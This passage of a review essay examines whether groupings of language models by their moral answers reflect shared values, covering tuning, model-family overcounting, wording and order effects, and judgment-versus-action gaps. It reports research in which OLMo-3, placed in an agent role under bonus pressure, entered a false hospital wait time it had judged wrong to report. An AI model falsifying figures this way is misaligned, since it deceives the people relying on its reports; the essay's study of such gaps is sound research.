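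A stricter comparison tunes the same base model in different ways. Zhang and colleagues trained two small models towards chosen values, once on example answers and once on preferences between answers. Training on examples shifted the score for power by 0.835 in both models, while training on preferences shifted it by 0.495 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.335 in Qwen2.5 7B. Preference training shifted Qwen's score for tradition by only 0.093. Deliberate tuning can thus change some values a great deal, but this doesn't show that ordinary commercial tuning made models alike.

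The same study proposes a regression to separate the causes across all 106 models. For each of the ten values, it takes the form:

score = β₀ + β₁ log(size) + β₂ (tuned or not) + β₃ (family) + error

This design is sensible, but it assumes that tuning has the same effect on every family. If tuning moves two families in opposite directions, the estimated effect could be close to zero even though both moved a long way. Estimating a separate tuning effect for each family would fix this.

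A **written specification** is a document that sets out how a developer's models should behave. The cleanest test would be to train the same model on two different specifications. The stress tests offer an indirect test, because OpenAI trains its models to follow a single published specification. All five OpenAI models passed a check against it in 76% of randomly sampled scenarios, but in only 18% of the scenarios where they disagreed most.

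Part of that drop is automatic, since five different answers are less likely to all be acceptable. The share of scenarios in which all five failed also rose, from 1.1% to 5.1%, which is better evidence of gaps or conflicts in the rules. The checkers were models too, and they often disagreed about what the rules meant. The results fit the idea that clear rules make a company's models answer more alike.

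But the specification can't explain all the similarity. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang, Sleight and colleagues read the specification as requiring models to present any point of view. The shared refusal went against that reading, so something else in the models' training must have produced it.

**Training on other models' outputs** could spread one model's patterns of moral decisions to other models. This is plausible because a few thousand human decisions were enough to change how small models allocated kidneys. Researchers could test it by training copies of the same base model on answers from different models, then checking whether each copy's decisions are closer to its teacher's than to the other copies'. None of the studies above made this comparison.

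The effect of **size** is easiest to see within one family and generation. In the 106-model study, Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters were 0.70, 0.91 and 0.77 from the human average, with no steady trend. In the stress tests, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, differed by at least half the scale in 10,160 scenarios after the researchers removed near-duplicates. These two models have the same developer and specification, so size may be the main difference between them, though their training may differ in other ways. This suggests that size affects answers, but it does not show that larger models converge. Testing convergence would require a small and a large model from each of several families, to see whether the large models are closer to one another than the small ones are, after correcting for noise.

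Zhang and colleagues report that models answered more consistently with each generation, from GPT-2 to GPT-5 and across versions of Qwen and Llama. This does not measure how similar different companies' models are. The average profile also changed between releases, as when Gemini 1.5 Flash switched from favouring passengers to favouring pedestrians. Two companies' models may therefore resemble each other for only one generation.

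### Counting one ancestor ten times

Most of these analyses treat every model as a separate piece of evidence. But a model family, meaning models from one developer that share a name and usually data, methods or ancestry, is closer to a single case, and its versions can form a cluster by themselves. For n models whose rows all correlate at r, the number of independent models they are worth is roughly:

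effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With ten versions and a correlation of 0.9, this gives 10/9.1, or about 1.1.

The results of the 106-model study depend partly on how many models each developer contributes. It reports that most frontier models are nearest to the same human type, the Dynamic Challenger. This is true of nine of the twelve models that its table lists as closed, or 75%, but six of those nine are from OpenAI. If each developer counts once, with Anthropic split between its two models, the share falls to 3.5 out of 6, or 58%. The stress tests have a similar imbalance, since ten of the twelve models came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

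One correction is to keep a single model from each family, repeat the clustering many times with a different choice each time, and see whether the groups persist. Averaging each family's rows, or weighting each model by one divided by the number of models from its family in the table, uses more of the data. When researchers bootstrap the models to estimate uncertainty, they should draw whole families instead of single models. Significance tests for clusters should also use one row per family, because a few near-copies can make a smooth range of models look clumped. These corrections may leave a study of a hundred models with only a couple of dozen rows.

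Models from different companies can share ancestry. Neuman and colleagues count Perplexity as a separate model in both of their studies, although it draws on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 as well as its own model. Its agreement with OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models is therefore weak evidence that independent developers arrived at the same ethics. Where developers don't disclose ancestry, researchers could measure how similar two models are on tasks unrelated to morality, for example by checking which wrong answers they share on exams. They could then test whether the models' moral answers are more alike than that similarity would predict.

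## Whether the groups survive changes of wording, order, language and time

Groups of models are stable only if the models differ from each other more than a single model's answers vary across questions with the same meaning. If two models differ by ten percentage points in how often they refuse to help the dying mother, and a change of wording moves each of them by twenty points, a study that words the question differently could easily find no difference between them, or the opposite difference.

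To apply this test, a researcher puts the same scenarios to every model in several wordings and splits the variance of the answers:

total variance = between scenarios + between models + model by wording + residual

The first part is large if some scenarios lead every model to keep the moral rule more often. The second is large if some models keep the rule more often than others whatever the wording. The third is large if a new wording changes different models' answers by different amounts. The residual is mostly sampling noise. A fuller split would add a part for wordings that shift all models equally, which do not affect the groups, and a part for lasting differences between models on particular scenarios, which also support groups.

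Here are four invented models and their probabilities of keeping a rule:

| Model | Wording 1, scenario 1 | Wording 1, scenario 2 | Wording 2, scenario 1 | Wording 2, scenario 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

With wording 1, A groups with B, and C with D. With wording 2, A gives the same answers as C, and B the same as D. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings is −0.5, which is worse than chance. A researcher who used only wording 1 would have reported two clear groups, but when the answers are averaged over both wordings, the models are evenly spaced and the groups disappear. Scenarios account for 41% of the variance, models for 23%, and the interaction between model and wording for 36%. There is no residual because the example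 has no noise.

Differences between scenarios often account for much of the variation in real data too. When Sauter and Schirmer gave their dilemmas to people, the variance between scenarios was about five times the variance between participants.

### How often a new version changes the verdict

To measure the effect of wording on everyday moral questions, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" community. They made three kinds of change to the story:

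- **Surface:** they removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as the weather.
- **Point of view:** they retold the story in the first person without Reddit's jargon, or in the third person.
- **Persuasion:** they added a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

They also changed the evaluation protocol (how they asked for a verdict) by asking for the explanation first, moving the instructions to the system prompt, or sending the story without instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the rewriting. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict.

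These are the percentages of verdicts that changed. The last row gives the percentage of posts on which three identical runs were not unanimous.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Persuasion | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| Explanation first | 21 | 13 | 27 | 30 | 22.8 |
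| Instructions in system prompt | 39 | 11 | 19 | 21 | 22.5 |
| No instructions | 47 | 53 | 51 | 69 | 55.0 |
| No change, three runs | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |

Qwen changed its answers most often overall, but no model was the most consistent under every kind of change. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent when the point of view changed and the least consistent when the instructions were moved. The protocol figures for each model come from only 100 posts, so they have standard errors of up to 5 percentage points.

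Trivial edits seem to change some verdicts, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat their effect as largely noise. They reason that surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, while three repeated runs failed to agree on 8.3% of posts. This comparison overstates the noise, because when one run out of three differs, only two of the three possible pairs disagree. Two single runs therefore disagree on about 5.5% of posts. For GPT-4.1 the figure is 2.6%, well below the 7.3% of its verdicts that changed after surface edits.

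The point-of-view figure probably overstates the effect of narration. The original posts came with Reddit's own verdict labels, while the retold versions came with neutral ones, such as "the main person is at fault", so the 24.3% reflects both changes. The figure for no instructions is even harder to interpret, because another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice. That model's verdicts matched those of two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time, while the raters matched each other 68% of the time. But part of the change was certainly real, because models without instructions often gave practical advice and blamed nobody.

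The study also allows a rough version of the stability test. On the original posts, pairs of models disagreed 29.2% of the time on average. A single model changed its answer 24.3% of the time when the point of view changed, and about 23% of the time after either of the milder protocol changes. Models therefore differed from each other only slightly more often than a single model's answers changed, and a study with a single prompt can't separate the two effects.

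Average agreement between pairs of models still rose by 0.6 points after the rewrites, partly because a model that had stood alone often moved to the majority verdict. This mildly supports the view that the models form one loose group. It is weaker evidence about subgroups, because average agreement can stay the same while different pairs become the closest. For instance, GPT-4.1 shifted towards blaming the other party, while DeepSeek shifted towards blaming everyone.

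Rewording can matter much more when a model acts as an agent. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* reports that in one stock-trading scenario, the rate at which DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules varied by 71 percentage points across versions of the scenario. The rate for Mistral Small 3.2 varied by about as much. Changing a manager's name or the stock had a weak effect, but rewording the sentences had a strong one. The two models could therefore look alike or opposite, depending on the version used.

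### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

The irrelevant anecdotes that shifted answers to the MoralChoice dilemmas come from a set of 60 distractors, half text and half images. Shaw and colleagues chose equal numbers of pleasant distractors (such as a picnic), neutral ones (getting ready for work) and unpleasant ones (a foul smell). Even on easy scenarios, unpleasant anecdotes lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral action by an average of 30 percentage points.

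Most of that drop came from the presence of an anecdote, whatever its mood. Mood explains at most a third of it, because no model's probability was more than 9 points lower after unpleasant anecdotes than after neutral ones. When Gemma 3 4B judged other people's everyday behaviour, however, unpleasant anecdotes raised its probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no anecdote, and by 53 compared with neutral ones.

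Such uneven shifts could separate models that otherwise answer alike. The shifts on longer Reddit posts were mostly of this kind, with no consistent direction across models. But three of the four main models had only three or four billion parameters, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, consistently shifted less, so the results may be weak evidence about the largest current models. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the shifts.

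A model can also give nearly the same answer when a change of wording should alter it. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 short scenarios by changing a few words in each. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4, people's average rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.9 to −3.8. The model also rated a campaign to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners almost as highly as one to release *wrongfully* convicted ones.

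People's ratings moved by an average of 2.2 points across the 30 scenarios, compared with 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. The models' correlations with human ratings fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.46–0.64 on the new ones. GPT-4o-mini would have scored as the most stable respondent on a rewording test that counted only changed answers. The original scenarios come from published psychology studies, so the models may have been reproducing judgments they had learned for that wording. A stability test therefore needs some rewordings that preserve the meaning and some that change it.

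### How most answers can hold while wording still matters

Choices were more stable in other checks. Chen, Choi and colleagues (*Growth First, Care Second?*, 2026) gave three models 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums, each with two options. When they reversed the order of the options, about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same.

This is compatible with the higher flip rates above. Reversing two options is a small change, and a choice between two options has fewer ways to change than a choice among five verdicts. The balance of each dilemma also matters, as a model from Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, makes clear:

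P(choosing an action) = σ[(θ ± m) / s]

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, from −1 to 1, and m is the effect of the question's form, which makes the action more likely to be chosen in one version and less likely in the other. s is how gradually the choice changes with the stance, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.1. With a firm stance of 0.6, the model chooses the action at least 98% of the time in both versions. With a stance of 0.1, it does so 95% of the time in one version and 27% in the other.

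The share of answers that stay the same when the wording changes depends on how many of the dilemmas are close calls. This is a problem for clustering because models mostly agree on clear cases, so most of the differences used to group them come from close calls, where wording affects answers most.

Huang tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations, on 20 established dilemmas. The yes-or-no answers depended heavily on how the question and options were presented. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning off, had a total bias of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Most of this was a bias towards the word "no" (0.70), and the rest was a bias towards the option printed last (0.21). GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias of either kind. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their positions, the model still had a bias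 of 0.42 towards confirming whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving or opposing an action. A check that only reverses the order of the options would miss both the bias towards "no" and the bias towards confirming.

Huang also had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, using different scales, directions and wordings. These ratings were much steadier. Stances typically differed by about 0.14 between forms of the question, on a scale from −1 to 1, and each model ranked the dilemmas in much the same order whichever form Huang used. Stances that a second model extracted from free-text decisions also agreed well with the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

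Most models ranked the dilemmas similarly, but Gemini 3 Flash ranked them differently, and its ranking held across forms. This is the best evidence so far that a difference between models can persist through rewording. Smaller differences take more forms to detect. Sonnet 4.5's stances differed from the average of all configurations by 0.13 per dilemma, about as much as one form typically differs from another. With a single form, this difference would be indistinguishable from noise, but averaging twelve independent forms would reduce the noise to about 0.04 and make the difference measurable. Huang did not look for clusters, and the main analysis used only 18 of the dilemmas.

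### When the choice of items changes the groups

In the study by Schröder and colleagues, the models formed groups only when the scenarios were altered. On the original scenarios, all four models correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. On the altered ones, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini correlated at 0.91, and Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments, correlated at 0.92. Correlations between models from different pairs were only 0.71 to 0.84. The familiar scenarios therefore did not show a difference between model families that existed at least among these older models.

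Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that much of what researchers call the cultural alignment of models comes from the design of the test. They asked five models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, listing the answers in reverse or asking for a number instead of the full text. On a 0-to-1 scale, these changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. When they clustered on only some of the six cultural dimensions in a second survey, the results were close to random and depended heavily on which dimensions they included.

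They also found that the high-level findings of Mazeika and colleagues' study of models' utilities did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent between two outcomes. Their results concern cultural attitudes. A direct test of model groups would compare the format effect with the spread between models rather than the spread between countries.

The dimensions that separate models may also be the least reliable. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models cluster by provider on a map of their moral foundations, with most OpenAI models off to one side. The main axis of that map mostly reflects loyalty. When Oliver and colleagues repeated their ratings of wrongdoing, loyalty had the lowest average reliability of the six foundations. Its reliability ranged from 0.05 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.57 for Claude. The two studies used different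 models and methods, but researchers should recompute the provider clusters without loyalty before relying on them.

Some groups could be stable for the wrong reason. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models tests of personality and risk-taking. Personality tests include opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A person who agrees with one usually disagrees with the other. Models that gave higher ratings to one kind of statement tended to give higher ratings to the other kind as well. From the correlation ρ between the two sets of ratings, the researchers computed how much of the variation came from a habit of answering high or low:

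share due to habit = (1 + ρ) / 2

For anxiety and related traits, ρ was −0.82 among people and 0.68 among models, which gives shares of 9% and 84%. Across five personality traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. The habit was weaker in commercial models but still present. It was also consistent within each model, at least on tests of the same type. This might partly explain why *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) found coherent and fairly stable psychological profiles in models.

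Nobody has shown that moral answers contain as much of this habit, but some moral tests could not detect it. All 90 vignettes in Oliver and colleagues' study describe bad behaviour, and a higher number always means "more wrong", so a strict model and one that favours high numbers would get the same profile. Most of the separation between the study's three groups came from overall severity, which is what such a habit would affect. Adding good deeds, rated by how *right* they are, would distinguish the two explanations.

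### Answers that depend on other models

Models are increasingly used together, with one model seeing another's verdict before giving its own. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 Reddit posts that had divided human commenters. In parallel debates, two models gave verdicts separately, saw each other's answers, and could then revise their own over up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in 0.6% to 3.1% of debates, and the other two models did so in 28% to 41%.

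When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 became the most conformist. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed on 66% of posts when they answered separately. When they answered in turn, they agreed in the first round about 90% of the time when GPT-4.1 went second, but only about 40% of the time when Claude went second. A clustering based on these verdicts could group the two models together or apart, depending only on which one answered first.

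The differences in how readily models revised their verdicts were more stable. When the researchers told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, all three revised more often in parallel debates, but GPT-4.1 still revised far less than the others. The researchers ran each debate only once, so the totals are more reliable than the result for any single post.

### Other languages and later dates

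Jin and colleagues found that languages form clusters based on one model's answers, which suggests that groups found in English may not hold in other languages. The effect of language also depends on the scenario. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared six leading models' answers across languages, using ambiguous vignettes about institutions. The answers varied more than eight times as much for a vignette about a state that preys on its citizens as for one about favouring relatives over merit. A study with only a handful of scenarios could therefore conclude that language matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which ones it used.

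There is less evidence about stability over time. Oliver and colleagues describe the profiles of their six platforms as mostly stable, but they collected all five rounds of ratings within five hours. They shuffled the vignettes between rounds and kept the prompt the same. The reliability of a single round was 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and between 0.69 and 0.77 for the other five models, which shows that most of the profiles were repeatable over those few hours. The researchers pooled the rounds before grouping the models, so they did not report whether each round alone would have given the same three groups. Anyone could check this, because the ratings are public.

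Over months, the main threat to the groups is a new model version released under the same name. Gemini 1.5 Flash's switch from favouring passengers to favouring pedestrians is larger than most of the wording effects described here, and repeating the questions many times in one afternoon would not have predicted it.

### What a claim of stability needs

A study that reports stable groups of models should include at least six steps:

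1. **Several question forms.** Presenting both orders is standard practice, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes, but the forms should also reverse the question and vary the wording. Each combination of model and form gets its own row, and rows from the same model should end up together.
2. **Held-out scenarios.** The researcher finds the groups with one set of scenarios and checks them on another.
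3. **Repeated runs.** These show how much of the distance between two models is sampling noise.
4. **A second algorithm.** The researcher reports the adjusted Rand index between the two groupings, not just two similar-looking plots.
5. **A null comparison.** The groups should be clearer than those the same method finds in simulated data with a single continuous group.
6. **A retest after updates.** The same questions go to the next version of each model.

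None of the main published groupings of models took all six. A dash means that the study did not report the step:

| Study | Question forms | Held-out scenarios | Repeated runs | Second algorithm | Null comparison | Retest after updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherrer and colleagues | Six | – | Ten per form | – | – | – |
| *Exploring Cultural Variations* | Five pairs of terms | Partly: two surveys | – | – | – | – |
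| bin Ahmad and Takemoto | One | – | – | – | – | Partly: several versions |
| Seror | One | Partly: resampled rounds | – | – | For consistency, not for groups | – |
| Oliver and colleagues | One | – | Five | Partly: a tree and a map | – | – |

Scherrer and colleagues did the most to deal with wording, but they averaged the answers across the six question forms before clustering, so their tree does not show whether each form on its own would have given the same groups.

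None of these studies applied the null comparison to its groups. This is the most serious gap, because the comparison needs no new answers from the models. Huang's data would suit the first step, since they already contain many forms of the same dilemmas for ten models. A researcher could check whether the rows group by model, by developer or by the form of the question.

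## What a cluster can and cannot show about a model's values

Even a cluster that passed every test of stability would only be a fact about answers. To conclude that its members share values, one needs three premises:

1. The models answer alike on the scenarios in the table.
2. They answer alike because they have similar dispositions, meaning tendencies to respond to the same features of a situation in the same way.
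3. Those dispositions also operate outside the test.

### Which differences the scenarios can reveal

The first premise rests on how alike the models seem, which depends on what the researcher asked and how they recorded the answers. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the strongest agreement in the literature. The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions expressing each of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models from American and Chinese companies then answered questions that each offered four of these actions. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value, and these counts correlated at 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair of models.

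These correlations compare ten totals per model, and totals can hide disagreement about particular scenarios. The average totals of 47 American participants also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' totals, so clustering by correlation distance would put the average participant in the same cluster as all ten models.

Individual participants differed much more, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98. But each answered only about 110 questions, while nine of the ten models answered 75,000. With 110 answers, a total of 10% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so some of the variation among participants is noise.

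The same models looked less uniform on a standard questionnaire about the same ten values. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average correlation with the others was 0.70, while every pair of the other models correlated above 0.85. Gemini is therefore an outlier on the questionnaire but indistinguishable from the rest on the other test.

The paper also has a map that shows each model five times, once for each subject area. The points form "two compact clusters", one for relationships and ethics and the other for careers, finance and education, so the clusters group topics rather than models.

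Most moral tests also don't check whether a model notices that a moral question exists. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Artificial dilemmas appeared in 37 of them, staged everyday situations in 24, and real-life cases in only 14. Almost all the papers used what the survey calls moral packaging, meaning scenarios that state the morally relevant facts and little else. Only one required models to pick those facts out of a raw stream of information.

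The scenario of the dying mother, for example, states that she is terminally ill, in pain and asking to die. In a real conversation, those facts might be scattered among complaints about a pharmacy and a question about doses. Two models that weigh the facts identically could still differ in whether they notice them. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) found that models did better than non-experts on vignettes with the relevant facts already picked out, but warns that such tests may overestimate models' ability because the models don't have to find those facts themselves.

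A researcher can answer this objection by making a narrower claim, such as "These four models give similar answers to short two-option dilemmas in English." Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on how the models behave elsewhere. The objection applies again when a paper drops the restriction. Khan and colleagues call the step from a narrow set of issues to others *extrapolability*, and treat it as an assumption that needs testing. Drawing scenarios at random from the questions people actually ask would support a wider claim, but few studies have done so.

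### The same answers from different causes

Models can give similar answers because they share a principle, but also because they tend to refuse sensitive requests, favor the first option, or imitate popular opinion. Reversing the order of the options shows whether a model favors the first one. The other explanations are harder to tell apart.

Take two invented models. Model A respects the wishes of clear-headed adults about their own lives, and model B gives whatever answer most people would give. The percentages are also invented:

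| Scenario | People who would respect the wish | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks to hear a grim diagnosis | 95% | Respect | Respect |
| A friend asks you to keep her pregnancy secret | 90% | Respect | Respect |
| A colleague declines to join a medical trial | 85% | Respect | Respect |
| A father wants to leave his money to charity | 70% | Respect | Respect |
| **New case:** a clear-headed neighbour having a heart attack asks you not to call an ambulance | 15% | Respect | Override |

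The distance between the models is zero on the first four scenarios, although in the fifth they give opposite advice about whether to save a life. Any sensible clustering method applied to the first four puts the models in one group, and resampling those four scenarios always returns the same result.

Better scenarios would have separated the two rules. Suppose the researcher chooses scenarios so that the rules disagree on one in five. The chance that the models still agree on all 20 of 20 such scenarios is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. More scenarios like the first four would not help, because the rules give the same answers to them. Varied tests can eliminate a rival explanation quickly, but only if they include cases where it predicts a different answer.

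*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested one form of the imitation explanation. In its scenarios, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models answered three questions: whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would report it. Each model answered all 1,296 prompts three times.

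On average, the models called reporting right in more than 90% of cases and chose to report in more than 90%. They predicted that people would report in only about half of cases, and less often when the culprit was someone close. So the models were not imitating the behavior they expected from people, though they may still have been repeating what people say is right.

The match between what a model judges right and what it chooses is weak evidence that its choices follow its judgments, because two answers that are both nearly always "yes" will mostly agree by chance. Reporting a crime is the clear norm, as the paper acknowledges. Dilemmas on which the model's judgments are split would be a better test.

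Fair treatment has the same ambiguity. A model may treat people fairly in general, or it may have learned to be careful whenever a prompt mentions race or gender. To separate these explanations, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (*Moral Safety in LLMs*, 2026) gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas in which one option was better for a particular person. The models decided first without knowing that person's race or gender, then again with this information, either as a plain label or hidden in a logic puzzle with clues such as "A and C have the same race".

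When models had first chosen the option that helped the person, the information made them switch away from it about 10% of the time with plain labels. With the puzzle, this rate rose by 4.4 percentage points, while the rate of switching towards the helpful option rose by only 0.9 points. Nearly all the models solved the puzzles correctly, so mistakes about who was who don't explain the shift.

The puzzle also separated models that had looked alike. These are the net effects when the person was a woman, in percentage points. A positive number means that the information moved the model towards helping her more often than away from it:

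| Model | Plain label | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.1 | +6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.9 | −11.2 |

With labels, the three models are within a point of one another, but with the puzzle, GPT-4o and DeepSeek are 18 points apart, about four times the standard error of the difference. Picking three close models out of 14 after seeing the results makes the contrast look stronger than a typical one. Still, the example shows that models with matching rows can respond differently.

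The cause of the shift is less clear, because the puzzle adds mental work as well as hiding the label. In a control where the puzzle had no demographic content, the extra work accounted for most of the shift in smaller open models. The missing label mattered more in the most advanced models, but their shifts were mostly modest, and some, including GPT-4o, became more favourable. The study is therefore stronger evidence that presentation changes how models compare than that their fairness is only a reflex. Asking the models to explain their decisions would not settle the question, since their stated reasons can misrepresent the cause.

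### From answers to actions

A model's values should also guide what it does. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers about described situations may not match its behavior as an agent, that is, when software connects it to tools that let it act. A typical questionnaire offers fixed options, allows one reply and leaves out most of the detail an agent would face.

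When Huang, Qin and colleagues compared the values that models claimed on the questionnaire with the values their choices expressed, the average correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. With only ten values, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, and averaging over ten models hardly narrows it because the models' totals were almost identical. Subject matter may lower the figure, since someone who values novelty can still advise a stranger to build up savings. The result is weak evidence of inconsistency, but it does not support the assumption that claimed values predict choices.

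*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides a more direct test. In one of its 248 scenarios, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the wait is under 30 minutes, and the bonus would pay for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked which option Dana should choose, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2, recommended reporting the true figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

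In one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, the model usually took an action it had judged wrong. The difference in format may explain some of this, because the model could reason before judging but had to act by replying with a single letter. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote a version of each scenario without the pressure. The model contradicted itself less often in these, even though they used the same two formats, so format alone can't explain the whole gap between its judgments and its actions.

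The gap appeared in OLMo-3 and in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the study detected none in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. Ai2 built Tulu 3 from the same Llama 3.1 base model that Meta used, so the difference must come from later training. A survey limited to what Dana should do would miss this difference and could put Tulu 3 and Meta's model in one cluster. All five are small open models, so the largest frontier models may behave differently.

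An earlier experiment by Strakhov and Claude (2025), which Reblitz-Richardson cites, found much larger gaps. Across nine models, 47.6% of 351 choices changed when the model had to act instead of choosing in theory. But the experiment sampled only one answer in each mode, at a temperature of 1, so some of these changes were probably sampling variation. The 47.6% also includes changes in both directions, while Reblitz-Richardson counts only changes towards the option that breaks the norm.

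When a rule protects people, obedience to rules and concern for people produce the same answers. Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought the actions of OLMo-3 and Meta's model closer to their own judgments, which could suggest that those judgments reflect a concern for people that pressure had overridden. But in scenarios where following a written approval rule would harm someone who was not present, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards the rule, which counts against that reading.

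*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found less benefit from reasoning. Across 4,941 scenarios, models often wrote dialogue that did not match the values they had stated, even when they reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than intervening in the reasoning. The two studies may differ because a model has more ways to depart from a stated value when writing dialogue than when picking a lettered option.

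There are two reasonable replies to the worry that models may not act on their stated values. First, people also fail to live up to their stated values, and few would conclude that they have none. Second, chatbots give advice as text, which is also what a survey collects, so a cluster may predict advice better than it predicts what agents do. But for the members of a cluster to have *shared* values, they would also have to depart from their answers in similar ways, and the contrast between Tulu 3 and Meta's model shows that even closely related models may not.

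### What a model's internals could settle

Researchers can also look inside the model for the causes of an answer. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. If the activations for texts about cruelty differ consistently from those for other texts, that difference defines a "care" direction.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found such directions for five moral foundations in seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and in their instruction-tuned versions. In every base model, each direction helped to pick out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the matching foundation, so the distinctions were present before any tuning. Some were faint, and the paper reports only that every direction ranked a matching post above a comparison post more than 55% of the time, where chance is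 50%.

Tuning made the care direction more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and the sanctity direction more distinct in Mistral 7B, but it made the directions for all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Yu and colleagues then added each direction to a model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire. The answers shifted steadily as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, so adding these directions can change a model's answers. But because the main test was a questionnaire, it provides little evidence about whether the same directions would change a model's actions.

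*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* compared six such directions, including one for liberty, in small OLMo models. The directions were separate but overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 in the one-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The study did not control for emotion, so the overlap may reflect emotional charge instead of morality.

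Moral psychologists often sort the six foundations into two categories. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into groups. Hierarchical clustering of the directions did not recover this division at any layer (stage of processing) in any of the models. In the one-billion-parameter model, care and sanctity were in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, although they belong to different categories.

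The non-significant result is weak evidence that the two groups are absent, because the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 whatever the data showed. Six items can be split into two sets of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have a p-value of 0.10.

Neither study tests whether two models give the same answer for the same reason, but their methods could help test this. Reblitz-Richardson's earlier work suggests where to start. In the models it covered, a broad understanding of morality formed during pretraining. Refusals depended on a thin control mechanism that formed in later training and used only a narrow part of that understanding, concerned with harm.

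Suppose two models both decline to help the dying mother die. A researcher could weaken the refusal control in each and ask again. If one model now helps and the other still declines, the same answer had different causes. If both still decline, and both change their answer when the researcher weakens the care direction, that would be much better evidence of a shared disposition than matching answers alone.

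Researchers have to compare models by effects like these because each model has its own internal coordinates, so the raw numbers from two models aren't directly comparable. The comparison also requires access to the models' internals, which outsiders don't have for Claude, GPT or Gemini. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) adds that current methods can trace some causal links in smaller models but can't confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations.

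### Two views of what a value is

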